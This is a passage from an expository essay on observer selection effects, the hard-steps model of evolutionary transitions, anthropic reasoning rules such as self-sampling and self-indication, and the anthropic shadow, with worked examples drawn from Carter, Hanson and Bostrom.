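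Other researchers who study these trends disagree even about the shape of the curve. Harper reports that one contributor to the 2020 book, Graeme Snooks, found an exponential trend, not a hyperbolic one. Another, Sergey Dobrolyubov, used a different growth model and put the singularity in 3930. The book's editors, Korotayev and LePoire, say in *The Singularity in Big History* that their contributors' views range from a technological singularity to a bounded S-shaped curve to no pattern.

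Korotayev has published two different readings of the years around 2029. In 2018 he read them as the beginning of a slowdown and saw no reason to expect an unprecedented acceleration of technology. In an article whose Russian title means "The world is on the threshold of the era of technological singularity", Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) put the probability of human-level AI by 2027 to 2029 close to one and expected a fundamental change in how humans evolve.

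## How the existence of observers shapes the dates

Memory biases milestone lists, but even a complete and perfectly dated list would be subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can reach us only from places where someone exists to observe it. A planet where life never began, or never got past bacteria, has no one to date its transitions. People can study only a history in which every step that led to them succeeded before their planet became uninhabitable. The gaps between the older transitions are therefore a poor guide to how fast evolution was searching.

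### Carter's coincidence

Astronomers expect the Sun to burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years, and humans appeared when the Earth was nearly 5 billion years old. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this rough match needs an explanation. The Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear reactions, while the time humans took to evolve depended on mutation and selection, so there is no obvious reason for the two times to agree to within about a factor of two.

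Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, set out his reasoning. Carter compared the Sun's lifetime with the time that evolution would typically need to produce intelligent observers on a planet like ours, and considered three cases:

- **Evolution typically needs much less time.** Humans should then have appeared on a much younger Earth. Carter found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for so long a delay.
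- **Evolution typically needs about as much time.** This just assumes the coincidence, and Carter thought it much less plausible than the alternatives.
- **Evolution typically needs much more time.** Most planets then never produce observers. On the few that do, the observers have to appear before their star fails, and they will probably appear fairly late. They will see the same rough match that we see.

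Carter chose the last case and concluded that observers like us are rare.

Carter's argument depends on unrelated timescales usually differing widely. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) checks this with a table of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives. Only 38 of them, or 1.3 percent, lie between a tenth of a year and ten years. The average across three examples of this kind was 2.6 percent. But half-lives range from tiny fractions of a second to far longer than the age of the universe, so the comparison supports Carter only if evolution's typical timescale could also have taken almost any value.

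### Why hard steps end up evenly spaced

Carter supposed that the path to observers included a few hard steps, which are necessary evolutionary steps whose expected waiting times are much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. Whether a step is hard depends on the time available. In Carter's comparison, throwing two sixes in a row is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with only a dozen.

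Let *T* be the length of the habitable window, and let λᵢ be the chance per unit of time that step *i* happens once the step before it is complete. The probability density for a history in which the *n* steps take times t₁, t₂, … tₙ is then

λ₁e^(−λ₁t₁) × λ₂e^(−λ₂t₂) × … × λₙe^(−λₙtₙ)

For a hard step, λᵢ*T* is tiny, so the exponential is close to 1 for any waiting time that fits inside the window. The expression reduces to

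λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ

Among planets that complete the sequence, every set of waiting times that fits inside the window is equally likely. The rates determine how few planets complete it, but do not affect when the steps happen on those that do.

We would get the same distribution by scattering *n* points at random along a line of length *T* and numbering them from left to right. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, all with the same average length, so

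average time of step *r* = *rT* / (*n* + 1)

The time left over after the final step also averages *T*/(*n* + 1).

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, illustrates this with a person who has one hour to pick five locks in order by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials, with ten numbers on each dial. The person rarely opens all five locks in time, but when they do, the averages are as follows.

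| Lock | Expected time with no limit | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Two dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Three dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Four dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| Five dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left over | – | 14 minutes |

The five-dial lock is ten times as hard as the four-dial lock, yet both take 14 minutes. The easy locks take about as long as they normally would. The hour represents the whole time the Earth stays habitable, including the part still ahead.

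The result doesn't depend much on the details. According to Hanson's blog post *New Hard Steps Results*, the statistician David Aldous extended it to steps whose chance of success starts at zero and rises steadily. In *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012), Aldous also considered the objection that evolution could have taken many branching routes to intelligence. He argued mathematically that the objection "has no force", although he called the wider theory highly speculative.

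### The five cases against the formula

Suppose there were five hard steps in a window of 5.4 billion years, which opened 4.5 billion years ago and will close 0.9 billion years from now. The steps should then be 0.9 billion years apart on average. The spacing of Yudkowsky's five cases looks quite different.

| Step | Average date from the formula | Yudkowsky's case | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
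| 1 | 3.6 billion years ago | Natural selection of replicators | More than 4.2 billion years ago |
| 2 | 2.7 billion years ago | Cells and DNA | More than 4.2 billion years ago |
| 3 | 1.8 billion years ago | Sexual recombination | 1.1 billion years ago, possibly 1.8 billion |
| 4 | 0.9 billion years ago | Brains with cumulative culture | 2.2 million to 100,000 years ago |
| 5 | Now | Writing and science | 5,000 and 400 years ago |

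Some mismatch is normal, because a gap between hard steps has a standard deviation of about 85 percent of its average. But the gap between culture and writing is much too short. The chance that a particular gap is shorter than *x* is 1 − (1 − *x*/*T*)ⁿ, which is about 1 in 500 for 2.2 million years. If cumulative culture began only 100,000 years ago, the chance is about 1 in 11,000. The two earliest cases are also rather close together, since both probably happened within 300 million years of the impact that formed the Moon. The chance that two of the five hard steps would come that early is about 3 percent.

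The selection effect by itself would spread hard steps out, so it does not explain why culture, farming and industry fall so close together at the very end of the record. That clustering must have another cause, such as the tendency to list more of the events we remember best, or a real change of pace.

A natural reading is that the last hard step came before culture and everything since has been comparatively easy. Hanson concluded in 1998 that our ancestors passed through at most one hard step in the last hundred million years. He noted that brain size relative to body size has risen fairly steadily in mammals and birds since the dinosaurs died out 65 million years ago, which doesn't look like a wait for one lucky event. He suggested that the last hard step might have been the egg that let animals breed on land, more than 300 million years ago, or some later change that made language possible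 in mammals.

Observer selection has little effect on how long easy steps take, so it distorts the recent dates least, and those dates are some evidence about speed. They fit the evidence that human designers work far faster than natural selection. But this supports only one very large change of pace, not a law covering five transitions.

### What the older dates can't show

The dates of the older transitions give us a rough minimum for how difficult a step was, but almost no maximum. Suppose a single hard step took 1 billion years in a window of 5.4 billion. Even after we allow for selection, this timing is about 800 times as probable if the expected wait was 1 billion years as if it was 100 million. But it is only twice as probable as if the expected wait was a trillion years. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) makes the same point about the origin of life, calling its early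 date "a selection effect, not a rate measurement".

This affects Yudkowsky's favorite example, sexual recombination, which Carter agreed lets large populations evolve much faster. Suppose that sex cut the expected wait for the next hard step from 10 trillion years to 100 billion. A hundred times as many planets would then produce observers. But because 100 billion years is still far longer than the window, the next step on those planets would still come an average of 0.9 billion years later, and the speedup would not show in the dates.

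The older half of the list therefore doesn't count for or against the law. Evolution may have been speeding up throughout that time without the gaps getting shorter, so the order claim could still hold even though the wait for sex was longer than the wait for cells. Showing that evolution did speed up will require other evidence, such as experiments on how quickly sexual and asexual populations adapt.

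A very early date is more informative, because easy steps tend to happen early. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) calculates the minimum odds favoring a quick origin of life over a slow one, allowing for selection. Microfossils from 3.7 billion years ago give 3 to 1, and carbon isotopes from 4.1 billion years ago give 9 to 1. The date of 4.2 billion years that Moody and colleagues estimated for the last universal common ancestor gives 13 to 1.

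An early start to life is good evidence that its origin was easy only if few of the later steps were hard. If the origin was the only hard step in our 5.4-billion-year window, it would fall within the first 300 million years on about 6 percent of planets where observers evolved. If it was the first of five hard steps, the figure is about 25 percent, because the other four also have to fit in the window.

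### Counting the hard steps

The average time left over is *T*/(*n* + 1), so anyone who knows how long the Earth will stay habitable can estimate the number of hard steps:

*n* ≈ *T* / (time remaining) − 1

In 1983 Carter took *T* to be the Sun's 10-billion-year lifetime, about half of which remained, and estimated one or two hard steps. Later research suggested that the brightening Sun would make the Earth too hot for life in about a billion years. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) therefore reduced *T* to about 6 billion years. About five sixths of that time has passed, so the formula gives five steps, and Carter considered anything from four to eight reasonable.

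The time remaining is, on its own, weak evidence of the number of hard steps, because it is a single observation from a wide distribution. With twelve hard steps, about 11 percent of successful planets would still have a sixth or more of their window left. With only one hard step, about 17 percent would have a sixth or less left.

Carter therefore looked for support in the fossil record, using a list of major changes by the paleontologist J. William Schopf:

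1. the origin of life, at an unknown early date;
2. photosynthetic bacteria, about 3.5 billion years ago;
3. eukaryotic cells, between 2.5 and 1.8 billion years ago;
4. sexual reproduction, about 1.2 billion years ago;
5. large multicellular animals, about 0.6 billion years ago;
6. human civilization, now.

The gaps after the origin of life range from about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years and average about 0.8 billion, close to the time Carter thought remained. Life seems to have appeared on Earth too quickly for its origin to be a hard step, which would reduce the number of hard steps from six to five. Carter kept six as an option because life might have begun on Mars, where conditions may have been suitable earlier, and reached Earth on meteorites.

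He found further support in geologists' division of Earth's history into four eons. Two of them are roughly twice as long as the others, so he assigned two hard steps to each long eon and one to each short one. This support is weak because someone who can assign one or two steps to each period can make many histories look evenly spaced.

In 1998 Hanson counted more hard steps, roughly seven to nine. He noticed that some changes in the fossil record coincided with changes in the environment. For example, large complex cells, which needed oxygen, appeared at about the time the oceans ran out of iron to absorb it. He took such periods to be partly time spent waiting for the environment to change, which left less time for the hard steps and shortened the typical gap between them to about 0.3 billion years. On his account, the Earth should also stay habitable for only about 0.3 billion years more.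 A remaining billion years would be surprising but possible, since the chance of at least that much is about 4 percent when the average is 0.3 billion.

Hanson was trying to explain why space looks empty. He used "Great Filter" to mean whatever stops almost all dead matter from producing a civilization that spreads visibly among the stars. Nine hard steps with expected waits of about thirty billion years each could account for most of this filter. But the emptiness of space is evidence, separate from the dates, that some step was improbable, and we can't tell from the dates which step it was.

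### A Bayesian estimate of the waiting times

Estimates of the number of hard steps vary widely. One researcher found that four fitted best, and another that as many as twelve fell within the 95 percent range. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues instead fixed a list of four transitions (the origin of life, eukaryotic cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and used their dates to estimate the expected wait for each, without assuming that any of them was hard.

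They began with a deliberately vague prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence. They gave equal probability to every power of ten in the expected wait, from a few minutes (roughly the doubling time of a fast bacterium) to 10¹⁹ years. They then updated on the dates. To correct for selection, they divided the probability of each history by the probability that all its transitions would finish while the Earth was habitable.

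In one of their main calculations, the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and remains habitable for 5.2 billion years in total. Life began 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes appeared 1.8 billion years ago, and sexual reproduction began 1.2 billion years ago.

| Chance that an Earth-like planet produces intelligence in time | Probability before using the dates | Probability after using the dates |
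|---|---|---|
| Better than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| Better than 1 in 10¹² | 39% | 1.4% |
| Better than 1 in 10²⁴ | 71% | 11% |

For scale, they put the number of stars in the observable universe at around 10²⁴.

The dates affect this calculation by ruling out short expected waits. But the prior already assigned an 82 percent probability to odds worse than 1 in 100, and the dates fit long waits and extremely long ones equally well. The extreme figures come largely from the upper limit of 10¹⁹ years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call arbitrary. They calculate that the limit would have to be lowered to about 4 billion years for all four transitions to make it an even bet that the chance of intelligence is better than 1 in 10. They find so low a limit unrealistic, since some transitions may have needed a rare combination of many parts. A biologist who expects these transitions to happen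 by gradual improvement could reasonably disagree.

Whatever the right limit is, the same dates are compatible with expected waits of a few billion years and with waits billions of times longer. Nobody can work out how much faster one era was than another when the speed of each is this uncertain, so the biological transitions don't support the claim about the size of the speedup.

This reasoning assumes that our existence is no evidence that intelligence is likely, because observers will find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarizes an objection by Whitmire, who thinks Carter should have asked how probable life on Earth was before anyone knew it existed. Judged this way, life's existence favors an easy origin. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that their result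 would reverse under the self-indication assumption, a rule that favors hypotheses with more observers. They point out that it would make a very large or infinite universe almost certain without any astronomical evidence, but they leave open whether the rule is correct.

### Steps that waited for the planet

In a February 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues reconsider a possibility that Carter dismissed in 1983, that evolution needs much less time than the Sun's lifetime allows but something delayed it. Carter could think of no reason for a delay, but Mills and colleagues think Earth scientists can supply several.

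The main example is oxygen. The early atmosphere contained almost none. Oxygen became a permanent part of the air between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, about halfway through the Earth's history so far, and reached roughly modern levels only 420 to 400 million years ago. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen. Open fires need about 88 percent. Humans and industry were therefore impossible for the first 91 percent of the Earth's history, however quickly evolution could have produced them. Eukaryotic cells and animals need less oxygen, but they probably also could not have appeared before its first permanent rise. The origin of life may have required oceans or an end to sterilizing impacts, and photosynthesis that produces oxygen may have required cooler seas.

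Mills and colleagues also question the main evidence that particular steps were improbable, which is that each seems to have happened only once. They offer two other explanations:

- **Lost rivals.** A step may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out. *Paulinella*, the amoeba that fairly recently took in a photosynthetic bacterium, has three known photosynthetic species, while the older lineage that did the same thing includes more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.
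- **Blocked rivals.** The first lineage to take a step may have filled the available niche or changed the planet. Early photosynthesizers could have outcompeted any newcomers. Their oxygen also destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun, so life could hardly begin again.

They grant that the hard-steps model fits a popular list of candidates, and don't claim to have refuted it. The candidates are life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest are only two or three times the shortest.

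Hanson replied in a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which he updated after the paper appeared. He grants that any one of these steps might have been delayed until the environment allowed it. But he argues that Mills and colleagues don't explain why the gaps between steps are similar in length, or why they are similar to the time the Earth has left. He can't see how this could be "anything other than a remarkable coincidence" without hard steps. He adds that if no past step was improbable, something else has to explain why we see no other civilizations.

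The even gaps are weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Hard steps come at random, so their gaps should vary a lot. With five steps in 5.4 billion years, all four gaps between them would be longer than half a billion years only about 10 percent of the time. The candidate steps are, if anything, spaced a little too regularly. This may be because some researchers have used even spacing to decide which events to count, in which case the spacing can't also confirm the model. The time remaining is better evidence, because nobody chose it. But if humans had arrived on an environmental timetable, at a random point in a window of 5.5 billion years, they would still have arrived in the last billion years about 18 percent of the time.

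Mills and colleagues suggest that oxygen was bound to build up once photosynthesis began, but it's still unclear why this took billions of years when it might have taken millions. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the Earth's pace was fast, typical or slow. Carter argued in 2007 that the rise of oxygen might have been a hard step or the result of one. In the scenario he favored, sex produced a greater variety of organisms, some of which buried more carbon when they died and so left more oxygen in the air.

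The two accounts can also be combined. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which the last two transitions were impossible until oxygen levels were high enough and vertebrates lived on land. This made shorter expected waits much more plausible, but they still found a more than 60 percent probability that the chance of intelligence arising was below 1 in 10¹². *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) presents another variation, in which disasters can undo a transition, since frequent setbacks might also explain why intelligence arrived so late.

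The dispute continues, and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) presents the environmental account as an alternative to Carter's. Both accounts break the link between dates and speed, which matters more for the supposed law of acceleration than which account is right. The older gaps reflect the length of the habitable window if the steps were hard, or the history of oxygen, temperature and land if the steps waited for the environment.

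### Evidence that could decide

Telescopes that can analyze the air of planets around other stars may provide the clearest test. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, and younger ones should often resemble the early Earth. If the origin of life was a hard step, nearly all such planets should show no sign of life. If life is easy but photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was hard, signs of simple life might be common and oxygen rare. Settling whether intelligence is a hard step would take evidence of other civilizations.

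A second independent origin of any step would also be strong evidence against a very long expected wait, which is compatible with only one success. Multicellularity evolved more than once, which is why biologists don't regard it as astronomically unlikely. Life on Mars would help only if it were unrelated to life on Earth, because rocks travel between the two planets and could have carried life with them. An older fossil would usually change the estimates much less. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that even evidence of eukaryotes from 3 billion years ago would not rule out an expected wait of more than a trillion years. But evidence that life began within 5 million years of the Earth becoming habitable would be enough to show that its origin is not extremely rare.

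Better climate models could also change the estimated number of hard steps. Carter thought that two hard steps would be more likely than five or six if the Earth had 2 billion years left, and the estimates of the remaining time that Mills and colleagues cite already range from 1.0 to 1.9 billion years.

Geologists can use evidence from Earth to work out what conditions each step required and when the planet first met them. If eukaryotes, animals and humans each appeared soon after conditions allowed, the environment probably determined when they appeared. Long delays would be consistent with hard steps. According to Mills and colleagues, there has been enough oxygen for eukaryotic cells for more than 2 billion years, but the oldest widely accepted evidence of such cells dates from several hundred million years after oxygen reached that level. There has been enough oxygen for humans for about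 400 million years, so oxygen alone does not explain why they appeared so recently.

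## What survivors can infer about the next transition

The transitions on Yudkowsky's list all happened, but we can't infer from that alone that such transitions tend to happen, or that another is likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom criticizes a broader version of this inference in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He calls it the Panglossian view, which holds that because biological, cultural and technological evolution have turned out well so far, we have good grounds to expect that they will continue to.

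### A record that every observer would see

Bostrom asks us to suppose that on 99.9 percent of the planets where life begins, it dies out before producing anyone who could wonder about their origins. People on the other 0.1 percent would look back on an unbroken record of success, as we do. Since we would see this record whether life's prospects were good or bad, he concludes that it is no evidence that they are good.

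A made-up example shows how much is at stake. Suppose that observers can't exist without four particular transitions. In an easy world, each has a 90 percent chance of happening on a suitable planet, while in a hard world each has a 1 percent chance. The chance that all four happen is

easy world: 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

hard world: 0.01⁴ = 0.00000001

Someone who picks a planet at random and finds that all four transitions happened there has evidence favoring the easy world by about 66 million to one. But someone who picks only from planets with observers will always find all four in either world, so the record has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses and the likelihood ratio is 1.

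We find ourselves on Earth without having picked it at random or searched for a planet with observers. The choice between 66 million and one depends on whether our existence counts as evidence.

Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that survivors can learn about the risk they faced from the fact that they survived. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with one of two guns, without knowing which is safer. If they survive, they can conclude that they probably picked the safer gun, even though they could not have lived to observe the opposite result. Crisford is confident of this if there is only one world. If millions of people play, however, some will survive whichever gun they all use, and it is less clear what a survivor should infer.

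### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers have two main rules for such problems. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) explains them with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this.

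Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, which here means a set of observers, such as all humans or all intelligent beings, and not a set of past cases. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then find that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because those rooms hold everyone if the coin landed heads but only 1 percent of people if it landed tails.

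Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favors hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. Tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms favors heads by the same factor, so heads and tails become equally likely.

In the example of the four transitions, self-indication restores the large ratio. The easy world has about 66 million times as many planets with observers, so our existence favors it by that factor. Under self-sampling, the answer depends on the size of the universe. If the universe is small enough that observers would probably never appear in the hard world, our existence counts against that world. In a very large universe, observers would almost certainly appear somewhere in either world, and all of them would find four completed transitions in their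 past, so our existence is little evidence for either world.

| Suitable planets in the universe | Chance of observers somewhere, easy world | Chance of observers somewhere, hard world | Ratio under self-sampling | Ratio under self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 0.000001% | 66 million | 66 million |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.001% | 100,000 | 66 million |
| 1 million | nearly 100% | 1% | 100 | 66 million |
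| 100 million | nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 66 million |
| 10 billion | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1 | 66 million |

The observable universe has something like 10²⁴ stars, so the last row is probably the relevant one. Bostrom's conclusion that the record gives no support therefore holds under the self-sampling assumption in a large universe, but not under the self-indication assumption.

The rules disagree in fewer situations than the table suggests. In the comments on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about a related problem, Lukas Finnveden describes two situations in which they agree. The first is a universe that contains both kinds of planet. If half of all planets were easy and half hard, about 66 million times as many observers would live on the easy ones, and we would conclude under either rule that the Earth is probably easy. The second is a reference class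 that consists mostly of observers who would exist in any case.

Self-sampling therefore removes the evidence only when the hypothesis concerns all planets and most observers exist because of the transitions in question. This makes a law of optimizer transitions harder to establish, since a law would hold on every planet. We may have good evidence that the Earth was favorable to evolution but little evidence that evolution generally gets this far.

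### Objections to both rules

Nobody has found a principled way to choose the reference class for self-sampling. It might include animals, future people or machines, and the answer often changes with the choice. Self-sampling also leads to the doomsday argument, which favors a smaller total number of people without considering any actual danger. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A person is certain to be among the first 200 billion if the total is smaller, but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance if it is larger. Our early position therefore favors the smaller total by a thousand to one.

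Self-sampling would distort forecasts of AI takeoff. If a takeoff led to trillions of new minds in our reference class, the rule would lower the takeoff's probability just because we live before it. It can even make people nearly certain how a fair coin will land before anyone tosses it, if one result would lead to a much larger population.

Self-indication avoids the doomsday argument because it gives more weight to theories with more observers, which cancels the effect of being early. But it can settle scientific questions without an experiment. If two theories of the universe fit all the data, but one implies a trillion times as many observers like us, self-indication makes that theory a trillion times as likely. A philosopher who relied on it would tell physicists that the experiment that could decide between the theories is unnecessary. Some defenders accept such results, including near-certainty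 that the universe is very large or infinite, to keep a rule that doesn't depend on the reference class.

A forecaster who can't choose between the rules should treat the evidence as much weaker than 66 million to one. Suppose the forecaster starts with even odds on the easy and hard worlds and gives each rule a 50 percent chance of being right. Self-indication gives the easy world a probability of almost 100 percent, and self-sampling in a large universe leaves it at 50 percent. Averaging the two gives 75 percent, or odds of three to one. Making the transitions in the example harder or more numerous would hardly change this, because doubt about the rule limits how far the evidence can move the forecaster.

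### Does evolution show that intelligence is easy to produce?

Shulman and Bostrom apply the two rules to an argument about AI that the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had both made. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so human engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The argument assumes that intelligence wasn't extremely hard for evolution to produce. If it arises on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, our ancestors were extremely lucky, and engineers can't count on the same luck.

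They also consider simulating evolution on a computer. They estimate that simulating a billion years of the world's nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Engineers could greatly reduce this computation by selecting directly for intelligence, which evolution did not do. But if intelligence is hard to evolve, simulating one planet wouldn't be enough, and the computation would be multiplied by the number of planets evolution typically needs to produce intelligence.

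Under self-indication, our existence favors the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which is enough to overwhelm any evidence from biology. There is a limit to how easily it can evolve, because observers would then usually appear on younger planets, and their civilizations might have reached Earth before we evolved. Shulman and Bostrom find that, even so, the probability that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve is negligible, although they accept that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

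Under self-sampling, researchers can look for evidence that observers would not be bound to see. One example is echolocation, the ability of bats to navigate by sound. Human evolution did not depend on it. If it were initially equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 percent or on 100 percent of planets with observers, finding it on Earth would make the 100 percent hypothesis 100 times as likely as the other. The same reasoning applies to a trait that humans did need if it also evolved in other lineages, because observers need it to evolve only once.

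The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to retrieve food. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, may be as intelligent as the great apes. So it probably doesn't take extraordinary luck for a fairly clever animal to evolve from one with a simple nervous system.

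This evidence doesn't show how hard the first and last steps toward human-level intelligence were. The shared ancestor already had neurons, which may have been very hard to evolve, and it may have had other hidden advantages. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but they all rely on light-sensitive proteins that a common ancestor already had. No animal besides humans has reached human-level intelligence, which might mean the last step is hard, or only that the first species to complete it takes over the niche and prevents others from following. A clever animal's brain might also work in a way that evolution can't easily extend, just as a chess program can't easily learn to do anything else.

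Crows and elephants may also have both benefited from the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. Ćirković (2007) argues in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* that only a narrow range of asteroids could have led to humans. A smaller one might have spared the dinosaurs, while a much larger one might have killed our ancestors. If the impact also opened the way for clever birds and other clever mammals, they are not fully independent successes. Octopuses are better evidence because it is harder to see how their intelligence could have depended on the impact.

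Timing gives Shulman and Bostrom's argument some further support, since the hard-steps model makes hard steps in recent human evolution unlikely. They conclude that under self-sampling, the evidence for the evolutionary argument is mixed and perhaps moderately supportive. AI systems are now better evidence than evolution about what engineers can build, but the method is still useful for judging lists of past transitions, where the transitions that observers could have existed without deserve the most weight.

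### Which transitions did observers need?

The cases divide roughly as follows, with farming and industry added from Hanson's list.

| Transition | Did observers need it? |
|---|---|
| Natural selection of replicators | Yes |
| Cells and DNA | Yes, or something that does the same job |
| Sexual recombination | Perhaps; nobody knows whether a lineage without it could have produced observers |
| Brains with cumulative culture | Yes, if an observer is someone who can discuss the question |
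| Farming | No |
| Writing | No |
| Industry | No |
| Science | No, but nobody could date the earlier cases without it |

Ancestry is an imperfect guide to what observers needed, because some inventions in our lineage may have been unnecessary and some outside it were essential. Mills and colleagues point out that oxygen-producing photosynthesis did not arise in our direct ancestors, although we could not exist without it.

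People lived for hundreds of thousands of years without farming, and there would still be human observers if it had never begun. The selection effect that guarantees observers will find the earlier transitions in their past therefore doesn't apply to farming, industry and science. The fact that these three happened is some evidence that such transitions are likely once a species has language and culture.

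A weaker filter still applies, because most people who ever ask the question live after these transitions. Suppose that on each planet with people like us, 10 billion people live before farming, and another 100 billion live after it if it happens. If farming has a 90 percent chance, about 90 percent of all people across a large universe live after it. If it has a 1 percent chance, about 9 percent do. Under self-sampling, finding ourselves after farming therefore favors the 90 percent chance over the 1 percent chance by about 10 to one, compared with 90 to one for someone who watched a single planet chosen in advance and saw farming begin. Under self-indication, the ratio is again 90 to one.

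Even this inference can fail, depending on the reference class. If forecasters count only people able to date the origin of life, everyone they count lives after science arose, so they cannot infer from the existence of science how likely it was to arise.

Repeated inventions are again more helpful. People independently began farming in several parts of the world and invented writing in at least three. No observer needed more than one origin of each, so the repeats are good evidence that neither invention depended on extraordinary luck. The cases of industry and modern science are less clear, because each spread from one region so quickly that we can't tell whether other regions would have developed it on their own.

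Observer selection limits what we can learn about whether a transition happens much more than what we can learn about its effects. Observers will always find in their past any transition that their existence required. Selection also distorts the dates of these transitions, since they all had to fit into the time available. It distorts the speedup from a transition only if the size of that speedup affected how many observers there would be.

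Suppose that sex speeds up the search tenfold on half of all planets and a thousandfold on the other half, and that observers then need one more hard step. The faster planets will complete that step 100 times as often, so about 99 percent of observers will live on them. These observers will overestimate the effect of sex on a typical planet if they judge by their own. If sex had the same effect everywhere, there would be no such bias.

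Farming and industry began after observers already existed, and neither had to meet a deadline set by the Sun. Faster growth leads to more people, which slightly biases the sample, but Hanson's estimates of these two speedups are largely free of selection bias. They therefore provide the least distorted evidence about speedups, though Hanson doubts that either transition was a change to the meta level.

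### Transitions that leave no historians

Some changes to the search may have failed quietly while other lineages carried on. A change that ended all life on its planet would leave no one to record it. So if we estimate the danger of optimizer transitions from our own past, we will find no fatal ones, however dangerous the transitions were.

Researchers have studied this problem mainly for natural disasters. Ćirković, an astronomer at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, gives a simple model in his 2007 paper. In a given period there is a probability *P* of a catastrophe, and a probability *Q* that our ancestors survive if it happens. Among the histories that still have observers, the share that includes a catastrophe is

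*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If a catastrophe has probability *P* and observers survive it with probability *Q*, the share of surviving histories that contain it is *PQ* / (*PQ* + 1 − *P*), which is never more than *P*. If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, the share is 1 in 11, so the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would typically find in their records. As *Q* approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concludes that estimates based on observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that are incompatible with observers. The anthropic shadow is the set of possible histories that nobody could live to observe.

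Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake. He accepts that survivors of a dangerous history will tend to find few catastrophes in it, but he thinks advocates of the shadow leave out that long survival is itself evidence that the history was not so dangerous. He compares the error to base-rate neglect, as when someone interprets a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

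Ćirković's numbers illustrate how the two effects combine. Suppose life has survived 11 periods with exactly one catastrophe, and that *Q* is 0.1. We can compare the hypothesis that *P* is 1/2 with the hypothesis that *P* is 1/11, the observed frequency.

| Evidence | Hypothesis it favors | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | *P* = 1/11 | 281 to 1 |
| Given survival, there was exactly one catastrophe | *P* = 1/2 | 3.9 to 1 |
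| Both together | *P* = 1/11 | 72 to 1 |

The observed frequency is a fair guide to the danger, because the full evidence gives the same ratio of 72 as an ordinary coin that lands heads once in 11 tosses. Someone who looks only at the middle row will wrongly think that the record badly understates the danger.

Thomas also answers the objection that we could not have observed our own extinction. He imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Only Jill could have seen life on Earth end. But both know the same facts about the Earth's history, so Thomas argues that they should draw the same conclusion about its volcanoes. The fact that Jack could not have had different evidence doesn't weaken the evidence he has.

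Jill's position is less decisive for the early transitions, because what she can infer depends on how she came to observe the Earth. If she had watched it from the beginning, its success would be strong evidence that the transitions were easy. If she had searched the galaxy until she found a planet with historians, she would learn very little from its success. Thomas makes a similar distinction about diet. A researcher who looks for 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet will find that none of them has died of a heart attack, whether or not the diet is healthy. If the researcher had instead chosen the same people at random when they were young, their survival would be good evidence for the diet.

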